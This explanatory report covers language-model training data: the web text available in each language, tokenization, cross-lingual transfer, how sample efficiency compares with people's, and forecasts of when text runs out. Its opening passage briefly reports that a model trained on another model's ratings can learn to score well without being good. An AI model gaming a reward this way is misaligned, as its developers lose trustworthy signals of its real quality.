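Ratings from a model are less reliable than a checker, because the model being trained can learn to produce answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek saw signs of this when it used such ratings for too long, and it limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. It also left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. Lean partly solves that problem for proofs, but essays have no comparable checker. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, for tasks with no reliable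 score, the company relied on examples prepared by people and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

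## How one model learns many languages

A program can check a mathematical answer, but no program can reliably tell whether a sentence is good Tok Pisin, a national language of Papua New Guinea. A model has to learn a language mostly from what people have written in it, and the available collections contain roughly 100,000 times as much text in Mandarin Chinese as in Tok Pisin.

### How much text each language has

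English accounts for 49.5% of the websites in W3Techs' monthly survey, *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), compared with 6.0% for Spanish, 5.9% for German and 4.9% for Japanese. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives shares of pages, rather than sites, for Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. In the July 2026 crawl, 40.6% of pages were in English, 1.3% in Turkish, 0.7% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic. Arabic has half as many pages as Turkish, even though it has several times as many speakers.

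Neither count measures the amount of text, because pages vary widely in length. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) cleaned almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots and published the result, which covers over 1,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The table uses some of their word counts, but its figure for English comes from FineWeb, an earlier collection by the same group, and its figure for Tok Pisin comes from Tyler Chang and colleagues' *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023).

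| Language | Text in the collection |
|---|---|
| English | 15 trillion tokens |
| Russian | 589 billion words |
| Mandarin Chinese | 544 billion words |
| German | 262 billion words |
| Polish | 73 billion words |
| Vietnamese | 51 billion words |
| Tok Pisin | 5.5 million tokens |

Models learn most of English grammar from 10 million to 100 million words. Polish has more than twice the 30 billion words that Zhang and colleagues' largest model was trained on. If Polish grammar takes about as much text to learn as English grammar, Polish has hundreds of times more than a model needs to learn it. Tok Pisin has too little text for a model to learn even its grammar.

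The number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, but *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has less than 0.3% as many tokens as English in MADLAD-400, another web collection.

The text available in smaller languages also tends to be worse. Software that identifies languages makes more mistakes on them, and Penedo and colleagues got their best Swahili model after throwing away almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili. A careful search can still find more text. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes a project that crawls the national web domains of south-eastern Europe every two years. Its second crawl collected 17 billion words in seven South Slavic languages, and only about a fifth of the content overlapped with the first. But the researchers increasingly had to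 check large sites by hand for machine-generated text.

### Is China short of Chinese text?

In *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, Stan (2026) reported on 8 August that Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, citing W3Techs. The W3Techs figure was 1.3% on both 1 and 15 August, up from 1.1% a year earlier. However, W3Techs counts websites, so a restaurant's website counts as much as a national newspaper's.

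Chinese makes up a larger share of online text than of websites. German has four and a half times as many websites as Chinese, but FineWeb2 contains twice as many words of Mandarin as of German. *AI* (2024), a briefing by the consultancy Sinolytics, put Chinese at 5.2% of the data in Common Crawl, four times its 1.3% share of websites. Chinese developers therefore have far less text than English-speaking ones, but the share of websites exaggerates the gap. Much Chinese writing is also in apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which, as Stan notes, do not share data with outside developers.

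Stan presents a government plan to build national datasets by the end of 2028 as China's response. The April draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan* (2026) mainly calls for industry-specific datasets, including images, sensor readings and recordings of robots at work, and for experts to label them. It also encourages synthetic data and a wider definition of fair use under copyright. The agency released the final version on 8 June, and Jiang (2026), in *The world faces an AI data crunch*, likewise describes data for specific sectors such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance. A medical dataset will contain some Chinese prose, but the plan would do little to increase the general supply of books, articles and conversation.

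*Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) describes a push to build large collections of Chinese text and technical standards for them. China has also set up a state-owned company to pool and sell data from different regions and industries, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. The motive is partly political, because Beijing thinks models trained mostly on English carry Western views on subjects such as human rights and Taiwan, according to La Nación's *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos*.

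### What languages share inside a model

A multilingual model uses shared parameters for its languages, and some of what it learns from one language helps with the others. If each language were learned separately, Hindi speakers would get a model trained on a few thousandths as much text as the English one.

Part of the sharing comes from the vocabulary. English and French both have the word "important", so a model may use the same token for both and learn about it from either language. Numerals, names and computer code also look the same in many languages. But shared tokens are not essential. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2020), Karthikeyan K and colleagues replaced every English character with an invented one, so this "fake English" shared no tokens with other languages. Skills the model learned in fake English carried over to the other languages almost as well as skills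 learned in real English.

Language models share features across languages, probably because languages describe the same world and have similar grammatical categories. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for something, such as the plural. A feature that works in ten languages reduces the prediction error in all of them, so training favours it over ten separate features. In 2025, Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues found shared features for number, gender and tense in two 8-billion-parameter models, and altering them changed the models' behaviour in several languages.

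Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku also represents meanings with features shared between languages. When researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active, while other features tracked the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", or those for one language with those for another, the answer changed accordingly. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

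### Do models think in English?

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), by Chris Wendler and colleagues, examines how Llama 2 gets from a question to an answer. Meta trained this family of models on text that was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A language model normally turns its internal activity into token probabilities only after its last layer. Wendler and colleagues applied that final step to the earlier layers too, to see what the model would have predicted at each stage.

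In one example, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The early layers gave no meaningful prediction. In the middle layers, the English word "flower" became the most likely token, although English appeared nowhere in the task. The Chinese character replaced it only in the last few layers.

Wendler and colleagues suggest this happens because the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to others. They prefer this to the more obvious explanation that the model translates into English, processes the text and then translates back. A follow-up by Clément Dumas and colleagues supports Wendler's explanation. When Dumas's team copied the internal activity for a concept from one translation task into another, the concept in the output changed but the language did not. Averaging the activity for a concept over several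 languages made the translations slightly better, which would be surprising if the model depended on the English word.

How much a model uses English internally also depends on its training text. Chengzhi Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on a lot of Japanese text used both Japanese and English in their middle layers. English still has practical advantages in models trained mainly on it. Lisa Schut, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar (2025) changed models' behaviour by adding patterns to their internal activity, and patterns taken from English sentences worked better than patterns taken from the language the model was using.

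A model can learn a fact in one language and fail to recall it in another, even when it shares concepts across the two. *ECLeKTic* (2025), a test from Google, uses questions about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the test's 12 languages. Models that could answer a question in the article's language often failed when it was asked in another. Grammar and general concepts seem to transfer between languages more easily than individual facts, so a model that writes fluently in a language with little text is still likely to lack local knowledge.

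### Why some languages need more tokens

The number of tokens in a sentence depends heavily on the language and on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary from bytes, the small units in which computers store text. Software finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, joins them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, most tokens in the vocabulary will be pieces of English words.

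The English word "water" is usually a single token. The Hindi word for water, पानी, has four characters of three bytes each. A tokenizer that joined none of those bytes would need 12 tokens for it. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues (2023) compared translated sentences and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others.

Speakers of these languages pay more when a company charges by the token, wait longer for answers, and can fit less text into a prompt. Token counts can also overstate how much training data a language has, since a billion tokens of Hindi may hold much less information than a billion tokens of English.

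Developers can fix most of this by making the vocabulary larger and building it from a more balanced sample. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported that a short greeting went from 145 tokens to 33 in Gujarati and from 27 to 24 in English. Gujarati speakers therefore went from paying more than five times as much as English speakers to paying about 1.4 times as much. However, Longpre and colleagues found that a model trained on a single language learned less efficiently with a multilingual vocabulary than with one built for that language, and the loss in efficiency was largest for English.

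### Transfer and the curse of multilinguality

Cross-lingual transfer is the improvement in one language that comes from training on another. It happens because languages have things in common. The curse of multilinguality is the loss of quality in each language when a model of fixed size is trained on more of them. It happens because the things languages don't share, such as most of their words, compete for the same parameters. Both effects occur in the same model, so a test score shows only their net result.

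The term "curse of multilinguality" comes from a 2020 paper by Alexis Conneau and colleagues, who trained XLM-R, a masked language model that covers 100 languages. They also trained smaller versions on different numbers of languages and tested how accurately the models identified whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially for languages with little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell for every language. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Making the model larger reduced the decline.

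In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang and colleagues tested which languages benefit when a model is also trained on others. They trained more than 10,000 small models on over 250 languages, varying the amount of text in each language and the amount added from others. For languages with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as having up to 33% more of their own. The benefit was larger when the added languages had similar grammar, while shared vocabulary made little further difference. Models consistently got worse at languages with plenty of text, and when too much text was added, they got worse at languages with little text too. But the largest model had only 45 million parameters, so the results probably overstate the harm for models thousands of times larger.

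Longpre and colleagues ran a bigger study at Google and several universities, with 774 training runs and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They evaluated 48 languages and estimated how much each of 38 helps or harms the learning of each of the others. Their measure compares a model trained on one language with a model trained on equal amounts of two. Suppose the single-language model reaches a certain loss after 42 billion tokens. If the second language made no difference, the bilingual model would need 84 billion tokens to reach the same loss in the language being tested, half of them in that language, and the score would be 0. If it needed only 63 billion, the score would be (84 − 63) / 42, or 0.5.

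English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. Elsewhere, help in one direction did not predict help in the other. The average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different ones, so the typical partner slowed learning down. (The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.)

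Longpre and colleagues suggest that a common script helps mainly because the languages can share tokens. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the fake English experiment and with Chang and colleagues' results. Languages with the same script are often neighbours that also share grammar, borrowed words and subject matter, which could explain much of the difference.

### What it costs to add languages

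To separate transfer from the curse, Longpre and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A × K^0.11 / N^a + B × K^−0.04 / D^b

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language. The constants E, A, B, a and b have the same roles as before but different values. The positive exponent, 0.11, represents the curse, in which more languages increase the penalty for limited model size. The negative exponent, −0.04, represents transfer, which slightly reduces the penalty for limited data as languages are added.

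Suppose a model with 2 billion parameters learns 10 languages from 40 billion tokens each, and its developers want it to learn 40 languages without getting worse at any of the first 10.

1. The size penalty grows by a factor of 4^0.11, or 1.16. To cancel this, the model has to be about 1.4 times as large, with 2.8 billion parameters.
2. The data penalty shrinks by a factor of 4^−0.04, or 0.95. Each language then needs only about 27 billion tokens, 32% fewer than before.
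3. Forty languages at 27.4 billion tokens each come to about 1.1 trillion tokens, 2.74 times the original total.
4. The computing power needed therefore grows by 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8 times.

Training one model on forty languages takes only about 4% less computing power than training four separate models on ten languages each, but it needs almost a third less text in every language. For most languages, text is harder to get than computing power.

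The formula assumes that every language supplies the same amount of new text, which is never true across 40 languages. A saving of a third would also do little for Tok Pisin, which has thousands of times less text than the example requires. Developers can get better results for such languages by further training a finished multilingual model. In tests with 2-billion-parameter models, this worked better than starting from scratch until a language's training text reached a threshold of between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, and few languages have that much.

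### Learning a language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to translate it from material in the prompt. They used a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and some 400 translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who had studied the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0.

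In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person. The model appeared to be reading a description of the grammar and applying it.

Seth Aycock and colleagues tested that interpretation in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024). They split the book into its translated example sentences and everything else, and gave models one part or the other. Almost all the improvement came from the examples. One of them is "Bal se sorat koraru", which means "The dog has bitten the fish". The book labels each part of the sentence, so a model can learn from it the words for "dog", "fish" and "bite", that the verb comes last, and that "-at" marks the object. A model that has seen thousands of translated sentences in other languages can use this without reading a chapter on word order.

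The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani. A conventional translation model trained on the example sentences also did about as well as a language model given the book. Grammatical explanations did help models judge whether a sentence was acceptable and label its parts.

Longer prompts have not made the task easy. In April 2025, Meta reported that Llama 4 Maverick, given the full book, scored 50.8 translating into Kalamang and 46.7 translating out of it, still below the human scores. With half the book, it scored higher into Kalamang, at 54.0. Meta has since replaced that model. Newer models may do better, but their results will be harder to interpret because the grammar book is free online and may have been in their pretraining data.

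### How well models do in smaller languages

Anthropic publishes its models' scores on a translated exam covering many school and university subjects, as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, reached about 98% in Spanish, 97% in Hindi, 90% in Swahili and 80% in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did almost as well in Spanish but reached only about half its English score in Yoruba. This would be expected if a small model has less capacity for languages that are rare in its training data.

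Scores on the exam somewhat overstate the models' ability in other languages, because the questions were first written in English for American students. In *Global MMLU* (2024), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that 28% of the sampled questions depended on knowledge of a particular culture, usually a Western one. A model asked in Hindi about American law can use what it learned in English, while a question about Indian law would depend more on Indian sources.

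Even so, the Hindi score is strikingly high for a language with so little web text. Anthropic does not publish how much Hindi text it trains its models on, but the open web has far less than 97% as much Hindi text as English. Most of the knowledge behind that score must have come from other languages, so a model needs much less text to use its knowledge in Hindi than it needed to acquire that knowledge.

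## How much more data models need than people do

A child in a Hindi-speaking family becomes fluent without first reading the trillions of words of English that a language model may train on. Researchers discuss this difference in terms of sample efficiency. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of skill. To measure this, you choose a task, a scoring method and a target score, then count the examples each learner needs to reach that score. If a person needs 20 examples and a model needs 2,000, the person is 100 times as sample-efficient at that task.

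The result depends on what each learner already knew, and discussions often mix up three different comparisons:

- **Learning a first language from nothing.** A newborn and a model with random parameters both start without any words.
- **Learning a new skill after an education.** An adult takes driving lessons, or developers train a pretrained model further on a new task.
- **Learning from a prompt.** A person and a model study the same short material, and the model's parameters stay fixed.

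How much more data models need than people also depends on the task. Even language models from 2022 were better than people at predicting the next token, so no amount of reading would bring a person to a modern model's loss. But people are better at learning to operate robots. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with one.

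### A hundred thousand times or a million?

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At just over 15 waking hours a day, that comes to 11 million words a year and 200 million by age 18. He estimates that the most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a million-fold.

The table shows how many tokens a model processes for each word a person takes in. A ratio of a million requires 200 trillion training tokens. The published totals for open models are lower, at about 15 trillion for Llama 3, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

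| Training tokens | Compared with a 12-year-old (100 million words) | Compared with an 18-year-old (200 million words) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| 40 trillion | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 200 trillion | 2 million | 1 million |

An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so converting tokens to words lowers every ratio by roughly a quarter. But 2,000 words an hour is a high estimate for a small child. It implies about 50 million words by age five, near the top of estimates that start at 6 million, and the ratio would be higher for a child who heard fewer words. For an adult and a model with a published training total, the ratio is roughly 100,000.

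These totals cover everything the model learned, including dozens of languages, law, medicine and programming. Much of that text covers things no 18-year-old knows, so the ratio for any single skill can be far smaller. Even within English grammar, the gap ranges from almost nothing on common patterns to over a hundredfold on yes/no questions with two auxiliaries.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

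People may need less data because evolution has already done much of the learning. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold that much learning. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values and so two bits of information, or about 750 megabytes in total. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes counts a whole byte for each pair.) A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes.

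The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so the genome contains less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information per synapse. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* uses a similar argument to estimate that about 99.9% of what people know, meaning the strengths of their synapses, comes from experience.

The genome therefore can't store knowledge the way a trained model's parameters do, but it could hold a short recipe that makes learning much faster. A participant in the online discussion *Scaling hypothesis 2* suggests that evolved biases give the brain useful structure from the start, while a language model has to learn that structure from its training text.

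Very compact rules can help a language model in this way. In 2026, Lee and colleagues first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns that simple rules had generated on a grid, then on ordinary text. The patterns prepared it better than 1.6 billion tokens of web pages did, and it learned up to 1.6 times as fast as a model with no preparation. This gain is small compared with a factor of 100,000, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce better biases.

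### What people learn through their senses

Children also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory input by adulthood. Counting that input would reduce the ratio of model data to human data, for a model trained on 40 trillion tokens, from 200,000 to somewhere between about a hundred and a few thousand.

Other ways of counting, such as including what a child sees, remove the gap. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A 12-year-old has been awake for around 200 million seconds, so if the second eye adds a fifth more information, the child's brain has received about 2.4 quadrillion bits from the eyes. At about 4 bits per token, 40 trillion tokens of text carry 160 trillion bits, so the child has received about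 15 times as much information as a model trained on that text.

However, most of what the eyes send is repetitive. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 600 million bits and learns almost nothing from them. The count also leaves out the images and video that many current models train on.

Patel objects that blind people miss most of this information but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is strong evidence that the volume of visual data does not explain human learning. The senses may still contribute, because blind children hear, touch things and find out what happens when they move them. Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no count, and signed conversation is language too.

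### Replaying memories

A person may also learn more than once from the same experience. The brain replays patterns of activity from recent events, including during sleep, so a sentence heard once could provide several rounds of practice. But to match 40 trillion tokens, a person would have to replay each of their 200 million words 200,000 times. Replay may help explain how people learn from so little data, but it adds no new information.

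EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns to predict how its moves will change a game. It uses those predictions to plan ahead, and it goes back over its old games to learn more from them. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15. It did very badly on some of the others. On Private Eye, where players must explore for a long time between rewards, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000.

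The program plans with extra computation instead of gathering more experience, which works well in a small world with fixed rules. Ordinary language model pretraining has no planning step, so part of the gap may come from how developers train models rather than from a limit on what neural networks can do.

### Learning a new skill after an education

Patel argues that evolution could not explain why models still need so much data to learn each new skill after pretraining. He writes that an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, while a pretrained model needs the equivalent of a hundred. That number is illustrative rather than measured, and the gap varies a lot from one skill to another.

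Driving is his most striking example. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have supervised its software for about 10 billion miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. But the teenager has already spent about 90,000 waking hours learning how objects and people move.

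| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Hours driven per hour of the teenager's lessons | 330,000 | 17 million |
| Hours driven per waking hour of the teenager's life | 75 | 3,700 |

Patel makes the same allowance for childhood and puts the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times or more, which fits Tesla's mileage better than Waymo's. Neither ratio measures sample efficiency exactly. The companies may not train on every mile, they also use simulated driving, and a robotaxi has to be much safer than a new teenage driver. The software must also fit on a small computer, and smaller models need more data to perform as well as larger ones. One version of the computer in Tesla's cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each.

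People rely heavily on what they already know, even in simple tasks. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. People took over 20 minutes to finish the redrawn game, compared with under two minutes for the original.

In mathematics, the gap after pretraining looks smaller. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 26,000 mathematics questions, making roughly 26 attempts at each. A hypothetical student working at a reasonable pace of ten exercises a day, 200 days a year, would complete 24,000 over 12 years of school. The model made nearly 30 times as many attempts as the student, rather than 100,000 times as many, but its pretraining had also included far more mathematics than the student would have read.

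### Is learning from a prompt a fairer test?

A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Patel's website objects that next-token prediction is a poor basis for comparing models with people because people are bad at it. The reader proposes learning a language from a prompt as a more realistic test, and suggests that models would be much more sample-efficient than people on it.

In the Kalamang experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

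The person also keeps what they learned and can build on it for years, whereas a model loses it when the prompt is gone, unless developers train it on the same material. Learning from a prompt therefore shows how well a model uses new information after pretraining, but not why pretraining takes so much text.

### Would a bigger model close the gap?

Larger models reach a given loss with less data, and the brain is very large. Patel guesses that leading models have 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, which is a crude assumption, the brain has about 20 times as many. He argues that size still can't explain the gap, because the Chinchilla formula implies that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data.

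The calculation starts with a model whose developers have divided their computing power in the best way between parameters and text:

1. Computing power is proportional to N times D. At the best split, adding 1% to N and taking 1% off D leaves the loss unchanged. The bigger model lowers the size term by a% of its value, and the missing text raises the data term by b% of its value. These changes cancel out, so the size term equals b/a times the data term.
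2. An infinitely large model has no size term. To keep the same total loss, the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + b/a.
3. The data term is B/D^b, so it grows by that factor when D shrinks by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the published constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. With the values from Besiroglu and colleagues, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, it is about 7.1. A gap of 100,000 would shrink to between 12,000 and 14,000.

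The result applies only to models with the best split between model size and data. Llama 3 8B trained on far more text than that split calls for, and the re-fitted constants give it a size term of 0.17 and a data term of 0.03. Removing the size term would cut the data needed by a factor of about 170, to 90 billion tokens. With the published constants, the factor is about 55. These figures are rough because the constants come from models trained on different text. Replacing a small model trained on a huge amount of text with a larger one could close much more of the gap than Patel's factor of ten suggests. The larger model would still need at least several hundred times as many tokens as a person hears and reads by 18.

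The constants also depend on how researchers count parameters, for example whether they include those that represent the vocabulary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) added or subtracted various fixed amounts from every model's parameter count, and the fitted value of a moved from 0.199 to 0.481. If b stays at 0.3658, the saving falls from about 17 times to 5 over that range.

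Equal loss does not guarantee equal skill either. Another reader on Dwarkesh Patel's website suggests that a model might become much better at learning from a few examples once its loss falls below some threshold. The formula can neither predict nor rule out such a change.

### What if model size and data interact?

The calculation so far simply adds the penalties for limited size and limited data. To let the two interact, Videau and colleagues raise the sum to a power k:

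L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. In their main fits, k is between 0.31 and 0.45, so extra parameters help more when there is plenty of text. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found that this form better predicted a larger model's loss. Xu and colleagues found that when text is scarce, extra text helps larger models more than smaller ones.

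The calculation works the same way with this formula, and only the constants differ. Two models have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, whatever the value of k, and the best split of computing power follows the same rule.

| Fit | a | b | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Chinchilla, Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
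| Videau and colleagues, another group's training runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own training runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Allowing for an interaction between size and data therefore still doesn't support the idea that size alone explains the gap. Videau and colleagues also fitted the Chinchilla formula to the same two sets of runs, and its constants imply larger savings, of about 14 and 8 times. To measure the interaction reliably, researchers need training runs that cover a wide range of tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) explains that when every run uses the same ratio, researchers can't separate the effects of size, data and their interaction.

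All of these formulas describe particular training methods. The writer Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, treats people's sample efficiency as a puzzle that current ideas about scaling do not solve, and proposes a very different way of training enormous models on little data. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from current models. In the discussion of *Scaling hypothesis 2*, Gwern replies to him that Chinchilla gives only "a loose lower bound" on how sample-efficient networks could be, because its training method was never designed to save data. The two positions are compatible, since a new training method could put models on a different curve too.

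Existing experiments are far from testing this. A person with 200 million words and 100 trillion synapses has two words for every million synapses. The five models that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded from their fit as outliers had less than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unexpectedly high losses. Xu and colleagues trained models with as few as about 0.07 tokens per parameter, still some 35,000 times the human ratio. Training a 100-trillion-parameter model on one pass over 200 million tokens would take about a fifth of the computation used for Chinchilla. However, the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes of memory, and the model would probably need many passes and a way to avoid memorising the text.

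## How much human text exists, and how fast it is being used

Until developers find a training method that needs as little text as a person does, they can keep enlarging their training sets only if people have written enough. *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised June 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much public text exists and when language models will have used all of it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues wrote the paper, and several of them work at Epoch AI.

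### Counting the text on the web

Google reports roughly how many pages contain a given word. If a word appears on one web page in a thousand, and Google finds 250 million pages with it, its index must hold about 250 billion pages. Villalobos and colleagues repeated this calculation for 100 words, from common to rare, using each word's frequency in a large sample of web text. The median result was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

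An average page in the Common Crawl archive has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. That makes 1,750 tokens per page, or about 440 trillion tokens in total. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

The method has some weak points. Google's interface for programmers returned about twice as many results as its website for the same words. The sample may also contain too much English. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one group that studies languages online puts the share for the whole web at about 20%. If that group is right, the web could hold 2.25 times as much text as estimated.

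As a check, Villalobos and colleagues separately estimated the amount of text from the number of internet users. They calculated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion in all the years to date. That total includes text that search engines can't reach, such as most Facebook posts, so it is an upper limit for the public web.

### How much of it is worth using

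Much of the web is spam, duplicated text or lists of products. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues relied on, a model performed best when trained on only the highest-quality tenth of the text from Common Crawl. Adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. Other researchers had kept more, so Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates.

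Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) then adjusted the total upwards, because a model can learn more from a text by going over it several times. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and repetition makes this equivalent to about three times as much. In the summary published with their revised paper, they put the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion figure corresponds to only about 100 trillion unique tokens, though people often quote it as the amount of text in existence.

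### When demand catches up

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If C is the total number of operations and developers follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens is:

D = √(20 × C / 6)

If computing power grows fourfold each year, as in the estimates Kim and colleagues cite, the need for text doubles each year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. Doubling every year from there would require 30 trillion tokens in 2025, 60 trillion in 2026, 120 trillion in 2027 and 300 trillion by the summer of 2028.

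A more detailed projection by Villalobos and colleagues combines past growth in training sets with expected growth in computing power. Its median date is also 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, roughly 1,300 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024.

New writing barely delays the date when training text runs out. If web text grows by 3% a year, the delay is about two months. The true growth rate is hard to measure, since old pages disappear as people add new ones, and Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade. Villalobos and colleagues assumed growth of between zero and 10% a year, and even 10% would delay the date by only about eight months.

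Developers' preference for small models matters more. Small models are cheaper to run, so many developers overtrain them, training them on more text than the rule of 20 calls for. With fixed computing power, the number of parameters times the number of tokens has to stay the same. A developer who wants five times as many tokens per parameter therefore needs a model √5, or about 2.2, times smaller and 2.2 times as much text. With demand doubling every year, this brings the date forward by a little over a year.

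Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining by a factor of up to 100 could be profitable, depending on how much people use the model. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would require ten times as much text. Llama 3 70B, with about 210 tokens per parameter, is overtrained by a factor of about 10.

The growth of computing power is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), and training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the simple calculation.

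| Assumption | Years from April 2024 | Date of exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| Demand doubles yearly, fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens | 4.3 | Summer 2028 |
| Web text grows 3% a year | 4.5 | Autumn 2028 |
| Web text grows 10% a year | 5.0 | Spring 2029 |
| Stock of 100 trillion tokens | 2.7 | Start of 2027 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion tokens | 6.1 | Spring 2030 |
| Five times as many tokens per parameter | 3.2 | Summer 2027 |
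| A hundred times as many tokens per parameter | 1.0 | Spring 2025 |
| Computing power grows fivefold a year | 3.7 | Start of 2028 |
| Computing power grows 2.5 times a year | 6.5 | Autumn 2030 |

If demand for text doubles every year, a tenfold difference in the stock changes the date it runs out by only 3.3 years. A rough estimate of the stock is therefore enough to estimate that date fairly well.

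### How the forecasts have held up

The paper's first version, from 2022, predicted that language models would use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Developers exceeded that amount in 2024 and continued training models.

Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of usable text because of new research, not because the web had suddenly grown. Carefully filtered web pages were shown to work better than curated collections in some cases, which made the estimate of high-quality text five times as large. Evidence that models can train on the same text several times multiplied the usable amount by another two to five. The current estimate depends on what counts as usable, so better filters or better ways of repeating text could change it again.

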